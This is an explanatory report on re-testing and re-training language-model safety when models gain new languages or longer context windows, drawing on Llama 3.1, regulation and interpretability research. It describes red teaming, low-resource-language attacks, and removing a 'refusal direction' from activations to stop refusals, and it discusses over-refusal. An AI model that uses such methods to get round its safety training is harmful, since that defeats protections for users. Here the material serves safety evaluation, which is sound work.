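# Re-running safety tests and safety training when a language model gains new languages or a longer context window

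## What changes when a model gains languages or a longer context window

Before a company releases a large language model, it tests whether the model will help with harmful requests, such as planning a violent crime, and trains it to refuse them. Much of this work uses short questions in English. If the company later extends the model to Thai or Hindi, or lets it take in a whole book at once, the old test results cover only part of what people can now do with it. Someone has to check which results still hold and correct the model's behaviour where they do not.

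Meta had to re-run its safety tests and safety training in 2024, when its Llama 3 models gained both languages and a longer context window within three months. Meta released Llama 3 in two sizes on April 18. It trained the models on sequences of 8,192 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), according to *Introducing Meta Llama 3* (Meta, 2024). A little over 5% of the training data was in more than 30 languages other than English, and Meta did not expect the models to do as well in those. In the model card, the fact sheet that goes with the download, Meta listed use in any language other than English as out of scope. Llama 3.1, released on July 23, could take in about 128,000 tokens, sixteen times as many, and supported eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai.

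Meta said in *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), published the same day, that it had scaled up its evaluations, red teaming (a deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave) and safety measures to match. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical paper by the Llama Team at Meta, gives the details. The team built safety benchmarks of more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. It acknowledges that nobody outside Meta can rerun the tests, because the prompts are internal. Newer models have long since overtaken Llama 3.1, but the case is still useful because Meta publicly described the whole process, from the training data to the red team's findings.

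### Tokens and the context window

Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,000 distinct tokens and, coincidentally, a context window of 128,000 tokens. Meta added 28,000 of the vocabulary's tokens for languages other than English. In a sample of English text, one token covered 3.94 characters on average. At that rate, 8,192 tokens hold about 32,000 characters, the length of a long magazine article, and 128,000 tokens hold about half a million, the length of a novel. The number of characters per token varies by language. When the vocabulary fits a language poorly, the same sentence splits into more tokens, so 64,000 tokens of Thai and 64,000 tokens of English hold different amounts of text.

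The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares it to a working memory, separate from the much larger body of text used in training. The limit covers the developer's standing instructions, the earlier turns of a conversation, any document the user pastes in and the model's own answer. A harmful request can therefore arrive alone or at the end of a very large amount of other material.

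Context windows have kept growing since 2024. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which is about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *parametric memory and context*. A developer who tested a model's safety at 128,000 tokens and then moved to a million faces the same problem as with Llama, though the increase is eightfold rather than sixteenfold.

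### Where languages and length come from

Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. It learns grammar and facts this way, along with whatever languages the text contains. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. About 8% of Llama 3.1's pre-training tokens, or some 1.2 trillion, were multilingual. Meta's software sorted web documents into 176 language categories, but Llama 3.1 supports only eight languages.

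A model can write in a language that its developer never prepared it for. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), written for companies that build products on Llama, warns that when this happens "it may appear as if the language was supported", although nobody has properly tested the model's safety in that language. The guide makes the product builder responsible for safe use in languages outside the eight that Llama supports, and suggests a language filter to keep unsupported ones out.

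The phrase "gaining a language" is slightly misleading, because the April models had already learned from text in dozens of languages and could quite possibly have answered a German question in German. Between April and July, Meta improved the models' ability in the new languages and also took on an obligation to train them to follow instructions in those languages, test them there and take responsibility for the result. The safety problem existed before the official support, and it persists in every language that the model partly knows but the developer has not listed.

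A longer window is a more definite change to the model itself. Meta left it until late in pre-training because attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples the computation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six stages, from 8,000 tokens up to 128,000, using about 800 billion tokens of training text. At each length, Meta kept training until the model's scores on short inputs had recovered completely and it could perfectly solve "needle in a haystack" tasks, which ask for one planted fact somewhere in a long text. These tests measure ability, so passing them at 128,000 tokens doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests at that length.

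Refusal comes mostly from the other stage, post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the model to make those answers more likely. For a harmful prompt, the good answer is usually a refusal. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or a program has marked one answer as better. Llama 3.1 was trained with direct preference optimization, which uses the pairs directly to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. A common alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate scoring model on people's rankings and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches the model when to refuse and when to help.

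A safety filter is a classifier, separate from the model, that checks the user's input, the model's output or both, and can block what it classifies as unsafe. Meta released one called Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1. It is a small language model trained to recognise 13 categories of hazard, plus the abuse of code-running tools. Filters can miss unsafe content and block harmless content. Anthropic accepts that the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless uses in exchange for a wider safety margin.

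### Two error rates

Measuring any of this takes two numbers, because a model can fail by helping with something harmful or by refusing something harmless.

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{harmful prompts that get an answer breaking the safety policy}}{\text{harmful prompts tested}}$$

$$\text{false refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless prompts that the model refuses}}{\text{harmless prompts tested}}$$

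Lower is better for both. The harmless prompts in Meta's benchmarks are borderline, meaning they resemble harmful ones. For example, one asks how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend, and a model that reacts to the word "steal" will wrongly refuse to answer.

Suppose a developer tests several models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 borderline prompts. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Violations | Violation rate | Refusals of harmless prompts | False refusal rate |
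|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 100% |
| Complies with everything | 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Ordinary model, in English | 30 | 3% | 80 | 8% |
| The same ordinary model, in Thai | 20 | 2% | 310 | 31% |
| Writes gibberish in Thai | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The model that refuses everything has a perfect violation rate, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* calls such a model "maximally safe, but not helpful in the slightest". The two rows for the ordinary model are closer to what a developer will see in practice. Its violation rate is slightly lower in Thai than in English, but its false refusal rate suggests that this is because it refuses far more requests of every kind in Thai. Those refusals are also a safety problem, since somebody who asks in Thai which medicines are dangerous to combine needs the answer. Meta says in the April model card that over-refusing could even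 be harmful in certain contexts.

The last row can mislead anyone who adds a language the model barely knows. Gibberish neither breaks a safety policy nor counts as a refusal, so a grader who applies the two definitions literally will record a perfect result. Testers can catch this by measuring ordinary helpfulness in the same language alongside the two rates. Meta did run helpfulness benchmarks in parallel, though its stated reason was to make sure that safety training had not made the model less useful.

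Neither rate measures how often real conversations go wrong, because Meta's harmful prompts include elaborate attempts to get round the model's training and its borderline prompts are deliberately confusing. Rates from two prompt sets are comparable only if the sets are equally hard, which is difficult to arrange across languages. Both kinds of measure were still in use in 2026, when Anthropic reported the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response from Claude Opus 5 and the share of benign requests that the model refused.

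### The loop of testing and repair

The work that follows a new language or a longer window runs roughly in this order:

1. Assess the risk. Who will use the new capability, and what could go wrong that could not go wrong before? With a long window, for instance, a user can supply an extremist group's handbook and ask for help in applying it.
2. Measure both rates under the new conditions before changing anything. Without this baseline nobody can say later whether the retraining helped.
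3. Red team. People and programs hunt for failures that a fixed list of prompts would miss. Meta's team included content specialists who knew particular regional markets as well as security experts, and it did find weaknesses peculiar to multilingual use.
4. Retrain the model on examples that address what the tests and the red team turned up.
5. Measure again, and include short English prompts, because training that repairs Thai can disturb behaviour that was fine before.
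6. Add or extend the safety filters, then measure the model and the filters together, since that combination is what users will meet.
7. Decide on release. The choice is wider than yes or no: a developer can launch five languages of a planned eight, or cap the input length.
8. Monitor. In its guide Meta advises product builders to track how often users report the model's outputs, and to read through those reports and a sample of other outputs by hand.

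After almost any step, the developer may have to return to an earlier one. Meta put Llama 3.1 through six rounds of post-training and held repeated red-teaming exercises, using the findings to improve both its benchmarks and its fine-tuning data. This is sensible, but if the same prompts go into both, the next measurement will partly reflect how well the model has learned those particular prompts, and a falling violation rate may mean very little. Developers usually guard against this by keeping a separate test set that they never use in training.

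Step 7 is harder for a company like Meta than for one that runs its model on its own servers. Meta publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, for anyone to download. It can release a better version later, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. Much of the monitoring also falls to whoever builds a product on the model.

### The two assumptions under test

A developer could skip nearly all of this repeated testing and training if safety learned in English carried over to other languages and safety learned on short inputs carried over to long ones. A model that refuses a harmful request in English would then also refuse it in Hindi, and would answer the same similar but harmless requests in both languages. It would still do both when a hundred thousand tokens of text came before the requests.

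Developers rely on these assumptions, stated or not, because post-training data contains few multilingual or long-context examples. In the supervised fine-tuning data that Meta used to make Llama 3.1 generally helpful, 3.01% of the examples were multilingual and 0.11% were long-context. The long-context examples averaged about 38,000 tokens, compared with roughly 850 for the whole set, so they made up about 5% of the text. The multilingual examples were shorter than average and made up under 2% of the text, spread over several languages. Meta collected safety examples separately, but these figures suggest that the model learns to be an assistant mainly from short exchanges in English and has to generalise to other languages and longer inputs.

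The assumptions have some basis, because these models generalise well. A model can learn a skill from English examples and use it in a language where it has seen few or no examples of that skill. Refusal might carry over in the same way, or it might depend on English wording or on the request looking like a short, isolated question. Nobody can tell which from the English scores.

Testing safety separately in new languages and in long contexts does not test the two together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a short Thai prompt and at the end of a long English document, but comply when the long document is in Thai. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports multilingual safety scores from short prompts and scores for long inputs from separate benchmarks.

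## Deciding which safety tests to run again

A safety score describes how a model with specific weights, instructions and filters responded to specific inputs. If the developer changes the weights, instructions or filters, the old score describes only the earlier version, and someone has to run the test again. If people just start sending different inputs, the old score is still correct, and the developer only has to write tests for the new inputs.

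### What each change invalidates

| Change | Results that no longer hold | Results that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Everything measured on the model, alone or with its filters, in every language and at every length | The filter's scores on a fixed set of texts |
| Longer window, same weights, by lifting a cap | None, but the new lengths have no results | Everything up to the old cap |
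| Longer window, same weights, by changing how the model represents position | Possibly everything measured on the model, short inputs included | The filter's scores on a fixed set of texts |
| A language becomes officially supported, same weights | None, but earlier tests in that language may be too thin | All existing scores |
| Changed filter | Everything measured on the model and filter together | Scores for the model alone |
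| Changed system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Everything measured with the old instructions | Scores for the model without instructions |

The decision is simplest when the model has new weights. Retraining in one language can disturb behaviour in another, so no old score carries over automatically. Because Llama 3.1 had new weights, Meta could not have relied on its April results even for short English prompts.

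The decision is harder for a longer window, because a developer can extend the window without retraining in two ways, with different effects on short inputs. Sometimes the model could already handle 128,000 tokens, and the developer had capped inputs at 32,000 to save money. Lifting the cap changes nothing for shorter inputs. In other cases, the developer adjusts how the model represents each token's position, for instance by scaling down the positions in a long text to fit the range used in training. If that adjustment is always on, it changes the calculation even for a ten-word question, and the developer should repeat the tests that use short inputs.

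A language that the model already understands needs more safety testing when the developer starts officially supporting it, even if the model hasn't changed. More people will use the model in that language, and they will have some reason to trust its answers. Fifty machine-translated prompts may have been a reasonable check while the developer was telling people not to use the language, but they are not enough once it advertises support.

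A new system prompt calls for at least a sample of safety tests in each language and at each context length. The model reads the prompt at the start of every conversation, but a rule written in English may have less effect when the conversation is in Hindi or after a hundred thousand tokens of other text. Changes to the system prompt are easy to overlook because they take only a minute to make.

Test results can also go out of date when the developer has changed nothing. If somebody publishes a new way of getting round refusals, earlier red-team results are little evidence of how well the model will resist attacks from then on.

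Repeating every test after every small update is impractical. A workable routine is to run a small, fixed set of prompts after each change, covering all supported languages and a few lengths, and to start fuller testing if either error rate changes. Because a small set can reveal only large changes, an update to the model's weights should lead to fuller testing even if those rates hold steady.

### What the rules require when a model changes

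The most detailed rules come from the EU, whose AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code agree to give the AI Office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation, such as a material change in what the model can do, how it tends to behave or how people use it. If the developer made the change deliberately and plans to release the changed model, it must complete a full risk assessment before the release. It may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies.

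The chapter's rules on assessment and reporting do not refer to a model's languages or context length. Its examples of a material change are further post-training, access to more tools and more computation when answering. Fine-tuning a model for Thai would be post-training, and a longer window usually means more computation per answer, so both could qualify. The developer makes the initial judgement about whether either change is "material".

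The chapter also allows lighter treatment, including no outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher on quick capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for harm to occur and know of no difference in behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The conditions don't specify the language of the benchmarks, and a developer that tested only in English could truthfully report knowing of no such difference without having checked the model in Thai.

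A company can close this gap itself, because the chapter requires signatories to choose trigger points for lighter evaluations between full assessments. It suggests defining them by time, training computation or user access, among other things, and a company could sensibly add a newly supported language and a longer maximum input. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

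The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must list the languages the model supports but need not give its context length, and listing a language does not oblige the developer to test safety in it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

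The Act does not define "substantially modified". Large developers have to publish a framework describing how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Two companies could therefore add the same language to similar models, and only one would have to publish a report.

Both sets of rules apply only to large models. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its top category above 10²⁵ training operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, which for the largest Llama 3.1 model gives

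$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}.$$

An equally large training run today would be over the European line and under the Californian one.

The companies' own policies focus mainly on how capable a model is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) commits the company to publishing a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy does not mention natural languages or context length. It is relevant to changes to filters, because Anthropic commits either to keep its safeguards as the last report described them or to track and report noteworthy departures.

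An earlier version of the policy, in effect from October 2024, had a more mechanical trigger. Anthropic was to repeat its comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training) or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months because frequent rounds left too little time for thorough tests. Testing at regular intervals has the advantage of eventually catching changes that nobody thought to include in a list of triggers.

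Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and advises OpenAI's leaders on deployment, and the company publishes its findings with each frontier release. These rules do not mention language or input length. Under them, a new language matters if it raises a measured capability above a threshold or weakens a safeguard, and OpenAI would have to test in that language to find out.

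AI companies made two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit in India in February 2026. One is to work on multilingual and contextual evaluations, as ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) reported. "Contextual" here refers to cultural settings, not the context window. The other commitment concerns evidence on how people use AI, so neither deals with input length. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the requirement to evaluate models in several languages clear but nonbinding.

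Most of this material is also about catastrophic risks. The EU chapter requires every signatory to assess four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must consider other harms too, but developers are largely left to check under their own safety policies whether, for example, a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a suicidal teenager in Hindi.

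### Which languages to test, and how thoroughly

The laws and company policies offer little help in choosing languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) is more practical. The Forum is an industry body founded by leading AI companies, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 spoken languages. Since no one can test them all in depth, the Forum suggests three tiers:

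- full evaluation for a set of high-priority languages;
- basic evaluation for a further set;
- a minimum safety floor, plus targeted research, for low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

The Forum would choose the top tier of languages by number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse a model, the variety of language families and scripts, and the availability of resources. For overall coverage, it also considers threat activity in the region, low-resource status and the likelihood that attackers will exploit weak safety coverage. These criteria conflict. Good test data and qualified reviewers are easier to find for German than for Khmer, but a model has usually had far more safety training in German. A developer that chooses languages mainly by availability will therefore put most of its effort where it is least likely to find a problem. The Forum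 asks developers to document such trade-offs, but does not say how many languages belong in each tier or what a minimum floor contains.

For adversarial testing, the Forum recommends a broader selection of languages. An attacker can use any language the model understands, even without speaking it, by translating the request and the answer with software. A language that few of the product's users speak can therefore still be the easiest one to attack through. A developer might reasonably leave Khmer out of its tests of everyday helpfulness and false refusals but include it in its red teaming.

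The Forum also calls for separate tests of the model and the deployed product. Safety can be worse outside English because the model refuses less reliably, because the filters around it miss more, or both, and each problem needs a different fix. Suppose a product gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful prompts in English and 4% in Thai. Either problem could produce those scores. If the model without the filter gives harmful answers to 4% of the prompts in both languages, the filter is stopping three-quarters of those answers in English and none in Thai. If the model's rates are 4% in English and 16% in Thai, the filter is stopping three-quarters in both languages, and the model needs retraining.

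For weapons and cyberattacks, even a correct violation rate may not measure what matters most, which is uplift, or how much further a person gets with the model than without it. A model that gives a confident but muddled answer to a forbidden chemistry question in Thai breaks its policy, but the answer doesn't help anyone build anything. The Forum wants developers to measure uplift for these risks, which takes subject experts, studies with human participants and a baseline of what people could do with their existing time, tools and expertise. The baseline depends on the language, because a web search in Thai turns up different material from one in English. For the same reason, English-only tests can underestimate the uplift from a model that draws on technical literature in other languages.

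A fixed list of prompts can measure policy compliance in twenty languages at moderate cost. An uplift study in even one additional language needs people who know both the language and a subject such as microbiology, and the Forum warns that such people are scarce. A sensible developer will use compliance tests to find the languages where refusals fail, then run uplift studies only in those where the model is also competent enough to be dangerous.

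A list of languages to test does not cover some of the weaknesses the Forum describes. People mix two languages in one sentence, or write Hindi in Latin letters, and a filter trained on text in one language and one script may miss harmful requests that the model can interpret. A web page or document that the model reads for a user can contain harmful instructions in another language. The meaning of a request can depend on a local idiom, and its danger can depend on how easily people in a given country can buy biological materials. Each of these weaknesses needs its own tests, in addition to translations of existing prompts.

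If prompts from an older English-language test set have leaked into the training data, a translation of that set may be compromised too, and such leaks are harder to detect across languages. The Forum recommends protecting test sets and replacing them regularly. It does not discuss input length, so the plan has to cover it separately.

### Working through a grid of tests

A developer might have a safety policy that covers 16 harm areas, support the same eight languages as Llama 3.1, and want to test inputs of 500, 8,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Each combination it scores separately, such as self-harm in Hindi at 64,000 tokens, is a test cell, so the full grid has 16 × 8 × 5 = 640 cells. The developer should measure the violation rate and the false refusal rate in each cell, both for the model alone and for the model with its filters, which makes 2,560 numbers.

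With 100 prompts per cell (a number chosen only for illustration), one pass through the grid produces 64,000 answers to grade. The model reads about three billion tokens, more than half of them in the 128,000-token cells. Large companies can afford the computation. Checking the grades in eight languages is harder, and a developer will want to shrink the grid before testing starts.

| Rule | Cells left | What the cut leaves untested |
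|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 640 | Nothing within the grid |
| Keep only 500, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens | 384 | Failures that occur only near 8,000 or 64,000 tokens, and the exact length at which a failure begins |
| Above 500 tokens, keep only six harm areas | 224 | Ten harm areas in long inputs, in every language including English |
| Above 500 tokens, keep only English, Spanish, Hindi and Thai | 176 | Long inputs in French, German, Italian and Portuguese |

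Of the 176 remaining cells, 128 cover every harm area in every language with short prompts. The other 48 cover six harm areas in four languages at two longer lengths. The developer has kept 27.5% of the cells but about 13% of the tokens, because most of the cells it removed were long ones.

The choice of the six harm areas should take into account both how severe a harm is and how much easier a long input makes it. Weapons and child sexual exploitation come first on severity, but some lesser harms become much easier with a long input. For example, a person can paste in thousands of stolen emails and ask the model to assemble a profile of someone's private life, which a short prompt could never support. Privacy may therefore deserve a place among the six ahead of a more severe harm that a longer input doesn't make easier.

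The four languages fit the Forum's advice on variety because they include three scripts and two language families. Spanish stands in for French, Italian and Portuguese, and English for German. This assumption is plausible for a model trained on plenty of text in all of them, but it would be a poor one if the developer had collected safety training data in Spanish and none in Portuguese.

The pruned grid is better than testing all eight languages in short prompts and all five lengths in English. That alternative would take 12 combinations of language and length, or 192 cells across the 16 harm areas. It would cover every language and every length, but no cell would test a long input in a language other than English. The pruned grid has fewer cells, and 36 of them test long inputs in other languages.

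The developer can check its assumptions by testing a random sample of the 464 cells it dropped. If a tenth of those cells contain a serious failure, and testing a cell reliably reveals it, a sample of 24 has only about an 8% chance of missing every failure. If just 2% of the cells contain one, that chance rises to about 62%. A small sample is therefore a good check on whether the pruning was badly wrong, but not on whether every dropped cell is safe.

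That brings the plan to 200 cells. The developer could then add short adversarial tests in 12 languages that it does not support, covering the six priority harm areas, for another 72 cells. The total of 272 is well under half the original grid and covers 20 languages instead of eight. The developer should publish a list of the cells it left out, with a reason for each, beside the list of supported languages. Otherwise customers may assume that "supports Portuguese" means the developer tested long Portuguese documents.

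### Many languages or thorough tests

How many cells to drop depends partly on whether the developer prefers to run a few prompts in many cells or many prompts in a few. The argument for testing many cells is that attackers look for the weakest point, and the developer does not know in advance where it is. A few prompts are also enough to find large failures. If a model answers half of all harmful requests in some language, ten prompts will almost certainly reveal it.

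Ten prompts are nearly useless for detecting low violation rates. If the true rate is 3%, they will produce no violations about three-quarters of the time, and the report will show zero. Native-speaking experts are also scarce, so broad testing tends to depend on machine translation and automated grading, which can make its results look more informative than they are. The Forum advises against relying on either alone. Translated prompts can miss harms that have no English equivalent, and in the international joint testing exercise that the Forum cites, automated grades differed materially from human grades in several languages.

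Much of the disagreement is about whether failures cluster. If safety weakens in a similar way across all languages with little training data, a developer can learn most of what it needs to know by studying two or three of them thoroughly. If each language fails for its own reasons, such as a gap in the filter's vocabulary or an idiom that the model misunderstands, the developer would have to test them all. It can find out which is closer to the truth for its own model by running the broad sweep first and checking whether the bad cells fill whole rows and columns or are scattered.

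Most developers should start with a broad, shallow sweep to find where something is badly wrong, then have the expensive native-speaking reviewers concentrate on those cases. The reviewers should also examine the most severe harms in every officially supported language, even where the sweep found nothing, because a 3% violation rate matters more for those harms and ten prompts would probably have missed it.

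## Why safety behaviour differs between languages

A developer who finds a high violation rate in Yoruba needs to know the cause before choosing a fix. More safety training in Yoruba may help if the model never learned to refuse in that language, but it won't help if the testers mistranslated their prompts.

The safety gap between English and other languages has narrowed in the best models. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark in four languages, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have perfect scores in English and on the whole set. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the whole set than in English, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the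 largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. English makes up a quarter of the set, so the model's average in the other three languages was about 0.49. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint testing exercise with human graders, also found that safeguards were only slightly weaker outside English.

Four languages are too few to show what happens in others, such as Yoruba or Khmer. Most research on causes uses small open models, because they fail often enough to study and anyone can inspect and alter their internal numbers. The findings may not all hold for the largest models.

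| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | Where the repair lies |
|---|---|---|
| Little safety data in the language | Fluent help with harmful requests | More safety examples in that language |
| Weak comprehension | Poor answers to harmless questions too | Better general ability in the language |
| Harm registers inside the model but does not lead to refusal | Internal activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts, even when the model complies | Recalibration, or a little training |
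| Mistranslated tests | Failures concentrated on badly translated prompts | A better test |
| Concepts that do not carry across cultures | Failures on well-translated prompts about unfamiliar things | Locally written tests and training examples |

### Scarce safety data and weak comprehension

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested three open models on 572 harmful prompts in English and in machine translations into 13 other languages. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model did not refuse in six of the languages.

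| Model | English | German | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Meta officially supports Thai in Llama 3.1 but not Japanese or Korean, although there is more Japanese than Thai on the web. Llama's rate in Thai is less than half its rate in Japanese, while Qwen and Gemma each have similar rates in the two languages. This is consistent with Meta's preparation for Thai having improved refusals in that language. However, Llama also did well in Dutch (3.0%) and Russian (3.8%), which Meta doesn't officially support, so a language doesn't always need its own preparation.

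Outsiders can't test the data explanation much further. Developers seldom publish how many safety examples they used in each language, and languages with few safety examples usually have little ordinary text as well, so comparing languages can't easily separate a lack of safety training from a lack of general ability. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, wanted to use an African language with proper safety training as a control, but found none among open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

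A model's weak grasp of a language can raise its violation rate, because it may miss the harm in a request, or lower it, because it may be unable to give any useful help. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tested models that accept images as well as text, found that attacks succeeded least often in English and Norwegian. It attributes the English result to more mature safety training, but suggests that the models may have been poor at following instructions in Norwegian. Oppong and colleagues found clearer signs of weak language ability in four small models working in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, including repeated text, switches into other languages and broken Amharic script.

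### Refusal directions

To find out whether a model that complied had registered the harm, researchers look at its activations. At each layer of its computation, the model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, average the points for each set at a chosen layer, and subtract:

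$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is an arrow from the harmless group to the harmful one. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed, in tests mainly in English, that such an arrow, which they called the refusal direction, can control whether a model refuses a request. When they removed the part of every activation that lay along the arrow, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added the arrow to the activations, the model refused even harmless ones.

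Wang and colleagues tested whether each language has its own refusal direction. Removing the direction taken from English prompts reduced refusals in all the other languages they tested. Removing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in almost every language. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Languages in which a model refuses reliably therefore seem to share one mechanism for refusing.

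If languages share the same mechanism for refusing harmful prompts, something else must explain why refusal fails more often in some of them. Wang and colleagues argue that the groups of harmful and harmless prompts overlap more outside English, so the model answers some harmful prompts that fall between them. They measured separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet it complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and under 4% in German. The researchers attribute the Yoruba score to unusually compact groups, but separation alone still does not predict which languages fail.

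Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, but tested only one model, Qwen2.5 14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The table shows its compliance rates after Ivanova removed each language's refusal direction.

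| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The Belarusian direction works nearly as well as the English one, while the Bashkir direction has almost no effect in English and even lowers compliance in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that transfer between languages is a matter of degree, and that directions from the most misaligned languages do not reliably change refusals in any language. The second conclusion is a little too strong, because the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. Adding the English direction halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, so the refusal mechanism can be partly triggered even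 in those languages. Ivanova is not a native speaker of the three languages and checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

### Harm that registers without a refusal

A model may contain a usable signal that a request is harmful and still answer it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested this in 23 languages on small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They classed languages with more than a 1% share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as high-resource, those with 0.1% to 1% as medium-resource and those with less than 0.1% as low-resource. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused harmless prompts much less often, averaging 9.8% in low-resource languages.

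Those averages combine very different kinds of failure. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals depended little on whether a prompt was harmful. In Amharic, it refused about 5% of both harmful and harmless prompts.

Next, the researchers computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and scored each prompt by how far its activations lay along it. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance even for the weakest. So harmful and harmless prompts still produced distinguishable activations in languages where the models often failed to refuse.

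The level of the scores differed between languages. In an invented example, a model refuses whenever the score exceeds 5. Harmful prompts score about 8 in English and 4 in Khmer, while harmless ones score about 1 in English and −1 in Khmer. The scores separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly in both languages, but the model refuses harmful prompts only in English. Aziz and colleagues found a downward shift like this for harmful prompts in low-resource languages. When they added the harmfulness direction to the activations, refusals recovered in many cases, though lower-resource languages needed a larger amount.

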